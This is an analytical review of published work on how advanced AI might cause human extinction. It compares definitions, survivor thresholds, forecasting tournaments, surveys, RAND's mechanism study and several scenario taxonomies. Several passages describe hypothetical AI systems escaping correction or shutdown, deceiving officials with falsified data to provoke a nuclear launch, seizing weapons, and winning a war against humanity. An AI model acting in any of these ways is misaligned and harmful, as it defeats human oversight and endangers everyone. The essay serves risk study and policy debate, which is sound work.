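# Pathways from advanced AI to human extinction: which deserve priority, and whether they run through ecological collapse

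## What counts as human extinction, and what must a pathway do to cause it?

Extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems, or people using them, kill every human. In 2023, many leading technologists signed an open letter that listed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, reports that many other research leaders think this outcome is highly unlikely.

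The proposed routes differ widely. An AI system might pursue goals its makers did not intend (misalignment) until people can no longer correct, stop or replace it (loss of control). People might use AI to build weapons, or AI might speed up a crisis between nuclear powers. Competing companies and states might hand so much of the economy to machines that industry crowds people off the land. Some of these routes are direct, killing people through disease or violence without first damaging the natural environment. Others are ecological, killing people by ruining the climate, air, farmland or living systems they depend on. Comparing the routes requires choosing one outcome to judge them all against, and writers on the subject use at least three.

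### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of every living human. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation but leaves survivors. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects while some people live on.

Of extinction, global catastrophe and existential risk, only extinction has a precise boundary. For global catastrophe, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, which today would be about 820 million people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths as enough for a "catastrophic" risk. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide existential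 risk into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may remain numerous and prosperous but have no real influence over where civilisation goes.

Threats can rank differently depending on whether they are ordered by deaths, extinction risk or existential risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one modelling estimate of more than 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, which would put nuclear war very high on a list ordered by deaths, but judges such a war unlikely to cause extinction directly. Disempowerment might kill nobody, so it belongs on a list of existential risks but not on a list of extinction risks. Epidemics killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, yet ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible path to human extinction with a natural pandemic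 as the main cause.

Extinction also does not require killing. In *Human Extinction* (2025), the demographers Swanson and Tayman consider a world in which births stop altogether. They find that if society also collapses, extinction could come around 2089. No one would have to track down the last survivors, because they would die without successors.

### How many survivors would be enough?

If some cause killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people, about 820,000 would remain, the population of a large city. Killing 99.999% would leave about 82,000 people, and killing 99.9999% would leave about 8,200.

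Whether such a remnant could recover depends partly on the minimum viable population, the smallest group that can maintain its numbers and genetic health over many generations. Several of the published figures come from people planning voyages to other stars, who face much the same question about the crew of a sealed ship. The lowest figure, 98, comes from *Computing the Minimal Crew* (2018), in which Marin and Beluffi repeatedly simulated a 6,300-year journey with randomly varied events and found that every voyage succeeded with 98 founders. But their simulated crew lives under yearly population checks, limits on offspring and rules about who may have children with whom. Survivors of a catastrophe would be unlikely to follow such rules, and *World ships* (2020) quotes Marin and Beluffi's own caution that 98 is "a lower limit".

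At the high end, the anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated that a crew would need 14,000 to 44,000 founders to be healthy after only 150 years. Marin's earlier paper, *HERITAGE* (2017), reran Smith's scenario over 200 years. The crew shrank to about 6,171 people, or 44% of its starting size, although hardly any of them were inbred. Population decline and inbreeding are therefore separate problems, and a group can have one without the other. Marin has suggested that the figure of 98 would also hold for survivors on Earth. Smith replied in NBC News' *How many humans would it take to keep our species alive?* that a genetic minimum "doesn't deal with real-world concerns".

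Work on actual human populations gives figures between these extremes. According to *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident*, the first people to reach Sahul, the landmass that joined Australia and New Guinea, needed at least about 1,300 founders to avoid dying out. Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* describes a study which infers that human ancestors once dwindled to some 1,280 breeding individuals and recovered. This is one interpretation of the genetic evidence, and the total population would have been larger than the number of breeding individuals. A small group may run short of labour before it runs short of genetic diversity. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, compares the time that survival tasks on Mars require with the time that settlers have. Larger groups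 have an advantage because many people can use a tool that one person makes.

Even Smith's upper figure of 44,000 is about a nineteenth of 820,000. A cause would have to kill roughly 99.9995% of everyone alive to leave fewer than 44,000 people.

The total number of survivors can be misleading, though, if they live in scattered groups too small to last. Luisa Rodriguez considers this case in an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, assuming 800,000 survivors, wrecked infrastructure and a disrupted climate. She estimates that a group needs at least 100 to 1,000 people to be genetically viable, and thinks it extremely likely that some groups would exceed this minimum or find one another. Leftover supplies would give them years to learn to farm and fish. She judges extinction "fairly unlikely" with 800,000 survivors, and guesses that it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000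 and 8,000.

Part of Rodriguez's reasoning is a simple calculation. If the 800,000 people are split into 800 groups of 1,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% chance for each, the result rises to 45%. But Rodriguez considers 99% far too pessimistic for groups of that size, and at 90% the result falls to about 1 in 5,000.

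This result depends mostly on the assumption that the groups die out independently, as Rodriguez acknowledges. Let q be the chance that a single cause wipes out every group, f the chance that a group otherwise dies out by itself, and n the number of groups. The probability of extinction is then q + (1 − q) × fⁿ. For the 800 groups, a q of only 10% raises that probability from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10. She expects droughts and outbreaks to be local, which seems reasonable, but a lasting worldwide cold would affect every group, and an adversary that searched for survivors might too. Her estimates also rest on limited research. By her own account, she spent about an hour on whether the groups could find each other and another on natural shocks.

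### What starts a catastrophe and what kills the last survivors

Calculations about survivors concern how a pathway ends, which can have little to do with how it begins. The initiating cause is whatever starts the pathway, such as misaligned AI, human misuse, war or unchecked competition. The killing mechanism is what people die of: disease, violence, hunger, cold or heat.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg base their classification of risks on this separation. They ask how a risk starts, how it grows to global scale, and how it reaches everyone. They call the last stage the endgame and identify five forms it can take. A lethal agent may be everywhere that people could live, like a toxin spread through the atmosphere. It may travel with people, as an infection does. Someone or something may deliberately seek out the survivors. The habitat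 may stop supporting human life. Or humanity may lose a capability it needs in the long run, and die out centuries later from a danger it could once have handled.

A single cause, such as nuclear war, can lead to extinction through different mechanisms. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe one war, started by a false alarm, in which soot darkens the sky, crops fail and people starve. In their second example, a conventional conflict escalates to nuclear war. The climate stays survivable, but civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster kills the remaining people, who no longer have the technology to avert it. Either trigger could lead to either outcome. Different causes can also share a mechanism. An asteroid impact and a nuclear war started by a false alarm could both kill by stopping agriculture for years, and the same food stores would help against both.

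AI can set off a chain of events that kills people without being the direct cause of their deaths. If an AI system provokes a nuclear war, people still die from fire, fallout and hunger, and the survivors' prospects depend on harvests rather than on the system's goals. An AI that means to leave no survivors is different because it can anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that any deliberate actor can do this, unlike an asteroid or a virus.

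They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Halving any of these factors halves p. A risk can therefore deserve great effort because c and g are very high, yet rank low as an extinction risk because e is small. Analyses of AI risk often leave e out. Chin models each pathway as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, these are a model with dangerous capabilities, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death. This pathway ends in a catastrophe by Chin's definition, but it doesn't include the further stage in which a global catastrophe kills everyone.

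### Who, if anyone, intends the killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is the fullest attempt to sort the AI scenarios by initiating cause. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, wrote it to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?". They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans. Their decision tree first separates unintentional omnicides from those with an intent to kill behind them, then sorts the intentional ones by who held the intent: states, other institutions, individuals, or the AI itself.

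Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each of the five branches with one story. In the unintentional one, an economy run by machines displaces farming and people starve. In the story about states, governments program territorial red lines into fleets of drones, one automated reprisal sets off the next, and leaders cannot stop the war without looking weak. In the institutional story, robotics companies fight their own governments until one of them releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain with the vaccine. In the story about individuals, people who want humanity dead rehearse in simulated worlds until their plan works. In the last story, AI systems win a war with the help of human allies, build an economy that needs no people, and then consume the living world, including humans, as raw material.

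Critch and Tsimerman use "intentional" broadly. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a killer is also responsible for unplanned victims, and count an omnicide as intentional even if the killers meant to harm only some people. The drone story therefore counts as intentional, although no government in it wants humanity to end. Critch and Tsimerman call their five categories exhaustive, and make them exclusive by placing each case in the first category that fits, so a war in which a hostile AI had manipulated a state into killing would count under states. Because the AI branch holds only the cases left over from the human branches, the tree should not be used to measure how often AI is to blame.

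It also gives little information about mechanism, since a pandemic could fall under any of the four intentional branches. And because the definition covers "almost all" humans, most of the stories can end before everyone is dead: the drone war kills almost everyone, the pathogen kills most people, and most of those left in the machine economy starve. If "almost all" meant 99%, some 82 million people would still be alive. Only the story of AI intent clearly ends with the survivors dead. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out falling birth rates because their subject is killing.

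### From hazard to failed recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki focus on why nothing stops the process, which such stories tend to leave out. In their chain for a sudden catastrophe, a hazard involving AI has real-world effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, and a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows. Preservation or recovery then fails too, which makes the result permanent. They offer the chain as an illustration, since stages can overlap and extinction could occur during the catastrophe itself.

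Every link needs its own evidence because each involves a different kind of claim. For the hazard, a laboratory test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that the model is inclined to use it or that anyone has given it the tools and permissions to do so. Spread depends on infrastructure, since communications need electricity, logistics need communications, and food deliveries need logistics. Sienicki and Sienicki cite network models in which failures cascade more easily through coupled systems than through separate ones, and add that applying this result to real grids requires knowing their connections and backups.

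Intervention works only if people notice the danger and act in time. Switching off one machine may not be enough if copies run elsewhere or if people have already acted on its output, and operators may hesitate when hospitals or power supplies depend on the system. Drills and measured response times could test this link, but not the last link, recovery, which depends on surviving populations, food and knowledge. Even if humanity failed to recover for a long time, that would not prove that recovery had become impossible.

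Estimating each barrier in isolation and multiplying the results is a mistake, because barriers can share a cause of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that five barriers each have an even chance of failing. All five fail together 1 time in 32 if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 2 if they all rely on the same communications network and fail exactly when it does. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of this kind of shared dependence, which weakens any argument that extinction is improbable merely because many things would have to go wrong.

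Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probability of a catastrophe, P(C), from Q, the chance that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment). The probability of a permanent outcome equals P(C) × (1 − Q), plus the probability of reaching such an outcome without a catastrophe. The added term covers a gradual loss of human influence, which may involve no sudden disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the equation and state that they do not estimate a probability of extinction. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities for their branches either, so neither paper can show that one route is more likely than another.

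## How do forecasters and risk assessments rank the threats?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of how likely each threat is to cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put misaligned AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. Among natural threats, he put pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and an asteroid or comet impact at 1 in a million. He estimated the total risk from all threats at 1 in 6.

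These are one person's judgements, and Ord warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size would leave AI far ahead of nuclear war but could put engineered pandemics level with AI. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is also an estimate of existential catastrophe, which includes futures where people survive under the permanent control of machines.

### The 2022 tournament

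Two years later, a much larger group tried the same task in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that 80 experts on the various threats and 89 superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate predictions on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and forecast again. The organisers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill into one good estimate for each threat, and they offered money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

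Accuracy prizes work poorly for questions about extinction, because no one would survive to collect them. The institute could score near-term forecasts against events, but for distant questions it rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers. The theory was that people who have thought hard about a question can also anticipate what other careful people will conclude.

The table compares the tournament's median answers with Ord's. The expert figure for each threat comes from specialists in that threat, and the figure for all causes comes from all the experts.

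| Threat | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

AI comes first in every column, but the order below it is disputed. Ord and the experts rate engineered pathogens as more likely than nuclear war to end humanity, while the superforecasters rate nuclear war as about seven times more likely than pathogens to do so. The two tournament groups' estimates for pathogens differ by a factor of 100.

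The ranking also depends on the outcome. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the superforecasters thought nuclear war the most likely cause of one by 2100, at 4%. They gave AI 2.1%, while the AI experts gave it 12%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figures by their catastrophe figures suggests that they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction but only about 2% of nuclear ones, which is why AI led their extinction list. These ratios of medians are crude, but they correspond roughly to the factor e in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone.

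In the tournament, "extinction" meant a human population below 5,000. This is looser than literal extinction, since some published estimates of the minimum viable population are well under 5,000.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts how months of paid argument failed to produce the hoped-for agreement between the groups. *Is It So Much to Ask*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that even the experts' 3% for AI was far below its author's own estimate and did not change it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

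Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. People who underestimate how fast a technology improves may also underestimate its dangers, though the inference is weak, since a forecaster who misjudged a mathematics contest could still be right about extinction. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute treats the link between short-range accuracy and long-range views of risk as an open question, and it plans to test the link as the questions set for 2030 resolve.

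### Where the figures stand now

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

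The answers depended on how the question was worded. When AI Impacts asked some respondents about the same outcomes caused specifically by a human inability to control advanced AI, their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. It should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause those outcomes. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the discrepancy means the survey can't fix the risk to within a factor of two. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People could hold that policy view at almost any estimate of the risk.

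The Forecasting Research Institute has started a three-year panel that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the May and June 2026 round, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters are, if anything, more worried than experts about moderate harm. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in the same round the experts' figures for an AI-related catastrophe were much lower, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

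In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The newer figure of 2% comes from a different panel, so the drop may not mean that experts have become less worried. The newer panel also expects the most capable systems to arrive late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it comes this century. The low figure for catastrophe by 2050 may therefore partly reflect an expectation that any catastrophe would come later.

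Since September 2026 the institute has also published forecasts of catastrophic risk made by a group of AI models. It considers the best of these models nearly as accurate as superforecasters. The forecasts cost little to produce and are easy to update, but they are hardly independent of human forecasts, because the models have presumably learned from text containing many human estimates.

In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published the year's most prominent ranking, a list of 17 threats to health this century. It gave two of them "extinction potential": malicious AI, and nuclear war followed by famine. For the odds of extinction from AI, the commission used the tournament's 2022 figures of 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too improbable before 2100, and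 mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*).

The commission included the other 15 threats on a different basis, the years of healthy life that better policy could save. Obesity ranked first, with about 23 billion. A list that includes both obesity and nuclear war makes sense for a health ministry, but being on it doesn't indicate whether a threat could kill everyone.

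### RAND's assessment for the US government

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares six hazards by the kind of harm they do, whether the risk is likely to grow over the next decade, and how good the evidence is, instead of ranking them by probability. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, produced the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security after Congress ordered a study of global catastrophic risk in 2022.

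| Hazard | Most significant consequences | Trend over the next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens nuclear, pandemic and climate risks; could destabilise institutions and infrastructure, and disempower people | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little data, little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones; severe ecological damage | Rising | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
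| Pandemics | Death and illness; economic and social disruption | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and damaged ecosystems; slower growth | Rising | Robust near-term temperature predictions, less certainty later |
| Asteroids and comets | Physical destruction; possible extinction from the largest | Steady or falling | Geological record and astronomical observation |
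| Supervolcanoes | Damage to the environment and ecosystems | Steady or falling | Clear that such eruptions happen; limited on when, where and global effects |

Willis and colleagues could give frequencies for hazards that leave a natural record. An eruption of the largest class comes about once in 15,000 years, and an impact big enough to devastate the whole planet about once in 10 million. They could not give frequencies for the hazards that people create. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%, and Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain". So the best-understood hazards are mostly the ones that are not getting worse.

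The assessment's summary lists human extinction as a possible result of the ecological damage from nuclear war, but in the chapter on nuclear war Willis and colleagues use the heading "Nuclear War Is Unlikely to Pose a Risk of Human Extinction". The two statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only the summary would get a more alarming picture.

Willis and colleagues also list what might help before, during and after each disaster. For response and recovery, they list stockpiles of food and medicine for nuclear war but mark the AI entry as not applicable, because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. Planners can't choose what to stockpile without knowing whether people will be short of food, vaccines or electricity.

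### Walsh's five scenarios

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, set out five scenarios in *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, published by the Australian Human Rights Institute in September 2026. Walsh listed them roughly from the vaguest to the most precise, and argued that this is also the order from least to most probable.

The last threat is that a superintelligent AI, one more capable than humans in every domain, would kill people in some way they could never foresee. Walsh considers this argument an annoying catch-22, because only another superintelligence could assess it, and thinks such a system may still be some distance away. The second-to-last threat comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns all matter, including people, into paperclips. Walsh objects that this confuses intelligence with power, because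 the paperclip factories would need planning permission and would be delayed by lawsuits and protesters.

Walsh ranks an engineered pandemic third of the five scenarios. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, which summarises his article, reports that he takes this danger more seriously because researchers have already used an AI model to design new viruses. He ranks it no higher because pathogens that spread easily tend to be less lethal, and because even the Black Death would probably do far less damage today, with modern medicine. Nuclear war ranks second. Human and technical errors have already caused near-misses, and the Stuxnet worm, which reached isolated Iranian machinery on a USB drive, shows that cutting a network off from the internet doesn't make it safe. False intelligence generated by AI could also push a military into a disastrous decision. Social disruption through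 misinformation ranks first, as the most precise of the five scenarios.

Walsh's ordering is useful because it gives reasons that others can assess, and some of them are open to dispute. Planning law and protest are obstacles only while people can still stop the system, and a loss of control would end that ability. Precision also doesn't make a scenario more probable. "Something nobody has thought of" is vague because it covers many possibilities, each of which adds to its probability. Ord gave unforeseen risks from human activity a probability of 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. Misinformation, Walsh's most probable scenario, kills nobody directly and doesn't end in extinction unless a war or a famine follows.

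### The personal estimates

Walsh was responding to a public argument that began earlier that month, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* then collected other people's estimates of what the industry calls p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

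The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put the probability of doom at 99.99%. Elon Musk put it at about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gave no number but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton said that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

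The collection isn't a representative sample, so it can't show what experts in general think. Details also change when others cite the forecasts. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", as Anderson quotes him, but the Forecasting Research Institute cites it as a 25% chance of human extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" correctly but gives the deadline as 2030 a few lines later.

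### Why the rankings are hard to compare

The first fault in these lists is that they mix causes with mechanisms. "AI" and "engineered pathogens" appear as rival entries in the same table, though AI is a possible cause and disease is a way of dying. If a misaligned AI, or a terrorist with AI's help, started a pandemic that killed everyone, the deaths could go under either heading, and writers choose differently. The *Lancet* commission counts new bioweapons made with AI under malicious AI. Critch and Tsimerman would put the terrorist under individuals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note in *AI Survival Stories* that if a weak AI gives a dangerous group the last bit of help it needs, one could say that something other than AI destroyed humanity.

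Suppose the chance of extinction through AI is 3%, the chance of extinction through an engineered pandemic is 2%, and half of the pandemic risk comes from AI-made pathogens. Adding the two entries gives 5%, but the true total is 4% because both entries include the same one percentage point. Counting this overlap only under pandemics leaves the two threats tied at 2%, while counting it only under AI makes AI three times as dangerous as pandemics, even though the underlying risks are the same. A grid with causes down the side and mechanisms across the top would solve this problem by placing each scenario in one cell, but none of the rankings above has that form. RAND's table comes closest to showing the overlap, because its entry for AI begins with AI's effects on the other hazards.

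The estimates also cover different outcomes. Ord's is for existential catastrophe, the tournament's is for a population under 5,000, and AI Impacts' is for extinction or severe disempowerment. The people Axios quotes meant anything from literal extinction to a loss of control over society. Cappelen and colleagues use "existential risk" to cover extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy, over a few thousand years.

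The outcome and period that forecasters are asked about can greatly affect how much they appear to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how, in April and May 2023, eleven people sceptical about AI risk and eleven concerned about it tried to find out why they disagreed. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics' median ended up near 0.1% and the concerned group's near 20%, a 200-fold difference. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40% for a broader outcome over the next thousand years, which included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The longer period must explain some of the narrower gap, but the institute changed the period and the outcome together, so the figures can't show how much the broader outcome contributed.

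Every one of these rankings except Walsh's, which has no numbers, gives AI a single entry. This third fault matters most for comparing pathways, because a figure of 3% for AI could be nearly all disease, nearly all war, or spread over many routes. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that they will not consider whether destruction by weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment is most likely. They don't need to, because they work from the ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or a ban might. If both fail, powerful AI might have goals that leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals don't. Doom requires all four protections to fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier protections have already failed.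 If each chance were one half, the product would be 1 in 16, or about 6%.

That is a sensible way to get a total, and it requires an optimist to say which protection will hold. But it can't show whether to spend money on vaccines or on nuclear command systems. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that even Coxon, whose resignation started the September argument, conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

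### Are such numbers worth having?

People who defend numerical estimates can point out that words hide disagreement. Two readers can agree that a risk is "small" when one means 1 in 20 and the other means 1 in a million. Governments also have to divide money between threats, which involves comparing them, whether or not anyone writes the comparison down. The estimates don't need to be precise to be useful for this. On Ord's figures, AI is 100 times more dangerous than nuclear war, and if each figure were off by a factor of three, AI would still be at least about 11 times more dangerous. Numbers also make it possible to show that forecasters were wrong, as the tournament's participants were about the Mathematical Olympiad.

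Only the near-term forecasts can be shown to be wrong in that way. Weather forecasters learn what 10% means by making thousands of forecasts and seeing what happens, but nobody has had such practice with extinction. When probabilities are small, estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director says that members of the public who answered in percentages gave extinction a chance of a few per cent, while others who answered in odds, with examples of rare events to guide them, gave less than one in a million. Specialists' answers presumably vary less, but the AI Impacts survey suggests that wording affects them too.

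Even professionals make mistakes with the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, the launch report for its panel, after a reader found that it had misdescribed the answers to a question about what other people would conclude. Shendruk objects that "10%" sounds like a measurement and so lends authority to a hunch.

These objections apply more to treating any one figure as a measurement than to using the figures to see where people disagree and by how much. Superforecasters and specialists differ 100-fold over engineered pathogens, which is useful to know even if neither number is right, because it identifies a question on which better evidence would change someone's mind. The numbers help least in choosing between mechanisms, for which hardly anyone has given estimates. A RAND scientist writing in Scientific American doubted that forecasts of AI extinction,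 often between 0 and 10% by 2100, help anyone make policy or reduce the risk. With an engineer and a mathematician, the scientist worked through how an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

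## What did RAND find when it asked whether AI could kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario "in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", as Vermeer put it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The reasoning behind the hypothesis was that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have.

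A single convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis. Failing to find one would prove much less, because the next one someone thinks of might work. A verdict of "not conclusive" is also less reassuring than it sounds because the word "conclusively" puts the burden of proof on whoever claims there is a danger. Aviation regulators, by contrast, make the manufacturer show that an aircraft is safe.

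Vermeer and colleagues counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of society. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone, which let them work with countable things, such as warheads and tonnes of gas, instead of guessing what a future AI might want. Their findings therefore aren't probabilities of extinction, because an attempt could be likely to succeed but very unlikely to happen.

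Their standard is close to the one ÓhÉigeartaigh applies to all catastrophes. To cause extinction, a catastrophe must kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. It must also overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and heating

Vermeer and colleagues found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They considered three ways AI might lead to a nuclear launch. A government might deliberately give AI a part in its decisions. An AI might deceive the people in charge with propaganda that makes a strike seem necessary or with falsified technical data. Or an AI might take control of the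 weapons without permission.

Vermeer and colleagues had two reasons for their verdict. First, strict safeguards in the command systems prevent AI from causing a launch "at present", as ABC News quotes the report. That could change if governments bring AI into the decision chain. Second, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they expect that some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland.

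The *Lancet* commission seems to disagree, since it said nuclear war followed by famine has "extinction potential". But someone could accept both its statement and Vermeer's. The headline summary in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) stresses that the likelihood is low, and Vermeer writes only that a nuclear war would "probably not" kill everyone.

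RAND was less certain about pathogens. Vermeer and colleagues judged that engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help it spread around the world. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening, and something would then have to find and kill them. The researchers could not determine whether this is a likely extinction risk and concluded that they "cannot rule out the possibility". ABC News notes that they pictured humans, not an autonomous AI, overseeing and carrying out such an attack, which would make human misuse the initiating cause and AI an assistant.

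Vermeer and colleagues don't think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people would move to places that stayed habitable, near the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it.

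The mechanism that came closest to refuting the hypothesis has the weakest connection to AI. Although it could kill everyone, Vermeer and colleagues didn't find a convincing account of how an AI would carry it out.

### Why only three mechanisms?

Vermeer says the researchers chose nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard them as existential risks. A month after the report, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that raises public awareness of such risks, published an objection titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to these three, and that they were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves.

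RAND's list leaves out several published scenarios. Two of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, the machine economy that displaces farming and the war between drone fleets, don't use any of the three mechanisms. Two of the six catastrophic AI risks Chin names, sudden and gradual loss of control, have no counterpart in the list.

RAND's focus on familiar mechanisms is defensible because researchers can estimate their limits, while nobody can calculate the death toll of an unknown technology. But leaving mechanisms out can only understate the danger, because a fourth would give an attacker another option without making the first three harder to use. RAND's verdicts are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the danger.

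Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that examining the mechanisms one at a time also understates the danger. They write that "a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together". No single method would then have to kill everyone, because another could kill the people it missed. They also warn that survivors of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, including a natural one, so extinction could follow even if a viable population survived the attack itself.

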